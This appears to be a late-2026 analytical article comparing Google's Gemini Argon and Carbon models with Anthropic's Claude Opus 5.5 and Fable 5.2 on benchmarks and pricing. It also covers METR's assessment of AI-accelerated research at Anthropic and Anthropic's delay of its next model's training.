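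The public version of Opus 5.5 has safeguards similar to Fable's. When these are triggered, an older model finishes the task: Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, and Opus 5 for biology and for work on developing frontier language models. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* acknowledges that this probably lowers the model's scores on some benchmarks. Customers get the same substitution, so the lower scores are fair for comparing products, but they understate what Opus 5.5 can do on its own.

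### Which Claude models Google put on its chart

Google compared Argon with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 but not with Sonnet 5.5 or Mythos 5.1. Readers could learn this only from the chart. The Stochastic Parrot searched the text of Google's two launch posts and found no rival's name in either.

Including Opus 5.5 was the choice that mattered most, and Google deserves some credit for it. Google could reasonably have shown only Fable 5.1, since Fable was Anthropic's top class, and Argon's weaknesses would then have almost disappeared. On FrontierSWE, which tests long software projects, Argon scored 55.0%, 1.3 points behind Fable 5.1 and 7.3 behind Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench Science, Argon scored 57.6% in Google's October table, above the 52.6% that Anthropic gives for Fable 5.1 but below Opus 5.5's 58.7%.

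Leaving out Sonnet 5.5 probably changed less. Sonnet was well ahead of Argon on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but Opus 5.5 and Astra had already beaten Argon there. Argon won on the Vals Index, where Sonnet was its closest rival, according to The Stochastic Parrot. Sonnet's absence mainly hid that Anthropic had two models ahead of Argon on the Artificial Analysis index, one of them a mid-tier model.

Leaving Mythos 5.1 out of a chart for the public was reasonable because the public couldn't use it. Mythos would have been the natural comparison for the security defenders who got Argon without its cyber guardrails, but neither company seems to have published that comparison.

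### Does Argon's full price equal that of Opus 5.5?

Yes. Since 1 December Argon has cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, exactly what Anthropic charges for Opus 5.5. Even the price of rereading stored input is the same, since Google's 95% discount brings $4 down to $0.20. (Anthropic also charges for putting text into storage, so the bills for a long-running agent may differ a little.)

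Google's price advantage therefore depended on which model Argon was compared with. Argon's full token price was two fifths that of either OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but it was no cheaper than the Claude model that beat it on most coding tests.

Anthropic had a clearer advantage in the cost of finished work. At full price, Argon costs more than twice as much per task on the Artificial Analysis index as Opus 5.5 on its "high" setting, if the Opus figure, which comes from a user's comment, is right. A large gap is plausible, since Anthropic cut its token prices by 20% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 and estimated that typical work would cost 40% less, partly because the new model needs fewer tokens.

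Gemini 4 Carbon, which is about to replace Argon, costs the same per token, so Opus 5.5 is still the closest rival on price.

### Fable 5.2 against Argon and Carbon

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day before Google opened Carbon to the public. Anthropic cut the price of both to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, described as 20% below the price of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI matched the new Claude price eight days later with GPT-6.2 Astra. That price is still twice Carbon's.

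According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models produce text up to 30% faster than their predecessors. Before the release, they solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Fable 5.2 went on general sale, while Mythos 5.2 remained restricted to vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

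Anthropic's table compares Fable 5.2 with Carbon, not Argon. The table below adds Argon's scores from Google's own charts and from Cognition, so small differences in that column mean little.

| Test | Argon | Carbon | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes a maintainer would accept) | 26.3% | 41.1% | 45.5% | 49.1% |
| FrontierSWE 2 (long software projects) | 55.0% | 61.2% | 62.3% | 69.9% |
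| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific research) | 57.6% | 64.8% | 58.7% | 74.6% |
| OSWorld 2.1 (operating a computer) | 74.7% | 81.5% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| AutomationBench (routine work across business software) | 51.3% | 53.9% | 42.5% | 51.4% |
| Chartography (reading charts) | 71.6% | 72.5% | 64.4% | 73.4% |
| AA-Briefcase, share of requirements met | – | 61.8% | 61.2% | 66.1% |
| AA-Briefcase, head-to-head rating | – | 1611 | 1800 | 1785 |

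Fable 5.2 beats Carbon on seven of these eight lines, by eight points or more on both coding tests and on science, and loses only on AutomationBench. Argon is far behind Fable 5.2 on most lines but almost exactly level with it on AutomationBench, which has been Google's best area since September.

Carbon and Opus 5.5 have the same token price, and each wins four of the comparisons. Carbon is better at science, business software, charts and, very slightly, meeting the requirements of an office assignment. Opus 5.5 is better at coding and operating a computer. So Google matched Anthropic in November at the price most businesses would consider, but it matched Anthropic's best model only in routine office automation and reading charts.

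On AA-Briefcase, Carbon met slightly more of the listed requirements than Opus 5.5, but its head-to-head rating was 189 points lower. If the rating works like the Elo scale used in chess, judges would prefer the work of Opus 5.5 about three times out of four. Argon showed a similar pattern in September. Google's models seem to do what an assignment explicitly asks for but still produce work that people like less.

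Anthropic chose these tests, so its results call for the same caution as Google's charts. Carbon has no score on seven of the 15 lines in Anthropic's full table. On FrontierCode, Fable 5.2 ran at "xhigh", its second-highest effort setting, while Carbon ran at "medium". But more effort might not have helped Carbon. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored lower at its maximum setting, where each task cost an average of $44.70, than at "xhigh".

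Those costs also complicate the choice between the Claude models. Fable 5.2 has the higher token price, but at "high" effort it averaged $6.72 per FrontierCode task, about half the $12.82 that Opus 5.5 averaged at its maximum setting for nearly the same score. Carbon might likewise cost more or less per task than its token price suggests.

Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard set-up on ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar environments. GPT-6.2 Astra scored nearly nine points less in the same set-up eight days later. Argon has no score on this test, so the result supports Anthropic's position at the frontier but doesn't show how Fable 5.2 compares with Google's model.

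On 26 November, after Google had released Gemini 4 Neon, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) published *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which compares the three companies' models on a new benchmark from SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm. The benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite poor software engineering. The paper calls Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive" and Neon "an impressive improvement from Google but still overrated". In August SemiAnalysis had declared Gemini finished, so even this grudging praise is a considerable change of opinion.

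### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Comparing products shows how far apart two companies are on one date. Whether Google can hold its position also depends on how fast each company is progressing. On 5 November, the evaluation group METR published unusually direct evidence about Anthropic's pace.

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data covered both released and unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

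METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have clear instructions and a clear way to mark the answer, so the finding may not apply to messier work.

The main measurement was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

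METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the later rise was less steep than it looked and rivals have less to worry about. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case comparing its models with theirs would understate its progress.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's pace had doubled, it would still be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers reported "signs of life".

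### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR states in the assessment that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It must have had Google in mind, among others.

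The missing material includes key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks, forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress, or how much more capability a company gets from the same computing power. The absence of these estimates is a serious loss because outsiders can't check whether better methods account for much of the acceleration, as they should if extra computing power didn't cause it.

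METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to list what it couldn't describe, so readers know what is missing. It took no payment other than free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. These are reasons to treat the estimate as an informed judgement rather than a result others can reproduce.

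METR's access exposed a gap between Anthropic's public statements and its private view. In August, the company's public risk report said research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the private version called an overall speed-up of more than two plausible, although Anthropic's central estimate was slightly below two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

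### What this means for a rival with steady progress

Google reported in October that AI had not significantly accelerated its research as a whole. If Google and METR are both right, Anthropic should gradually pull ahead of Google. The table shows the lead Anthropic would gain in six months if the two companies started level and Google kept progressing at Anthropic's old pace.

| Estimate of Anthropic's speed | Lead gained in six months |
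|---|---|
| 1.1 times its old pace (lowest) | About 2½ weeks of Google's progress |
| 1.4 times (all developers' models) | About 2½ months |
| 1.9 times (main measurement) | About 5½ months |
| 2.9 times (highest) | About 11½ months |

The range includes both a negligible lead and a decisive one. The assumption about Google is also shaky, because nobody outside the company knows how its steady pace compares with Anthropic's old one, and a steady pace could still be fast for a company with more computing power.

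The gap between Google's and Anthropic's models did not widen consistently across the autumn's releases. On FrontierCode 2.0, Argon was 19 points behind Opus 5.5, while Carbon was 8 behind Fable 5.2. Google also narrowed the gap on computer use. But the gap grew from 7 points to 9 on FrontierSWE, and from 1 to 10 on Terminal-Bench Science. Six weeks is too short a period to measure a trend, especially when each company decides which finished models to hold back.

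Google's self-assessment may also be too cautious, as Anthropic's public wording in August seems to have been. An outside investigation like METR's would settle more than further product comparisons.

### Anthropic's delay and the pause in releases

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

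Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the delay.

The estimate concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive, not when Anthropic ships its next product, so it can't be converted directly into a lead for Google. What it implies for Google depends on why the number is so small. If Anthropic loses little because its researchers keep working and can start the January run with better methods, Google gains very little. If the number is small because other companies would reach the same capabilities at nearly the same time, Anthropic could lose several weeks to them. Both explanations are probably partly right, and the first looks important because METR traced Anthropic's acceleration mainly to research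 help from AI, most of which can continue during the delay.

The pause in releases gives Google the better opportunity because it has no end date. While it lasts, Google can improve on Carbon and Neon, and Anthropic can't release a new frontier model to the public in response. Google would still have to overtake Fable 5.2, which remains on sale, and OpenAI has the same opportunity and starts from a stronger position. The pause also doesn't stop Anthropic from building better models for its own use, so Google could catch up with the Claude models on sale and still fall further behind Anthropic's internal models.

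Neither decision had visibly helped Google by early December. Even Google took at least ten weeks to get from pre-training to Argon's announcement, so a model Anthropic had begun on schedule would probably not have reached customers before February.
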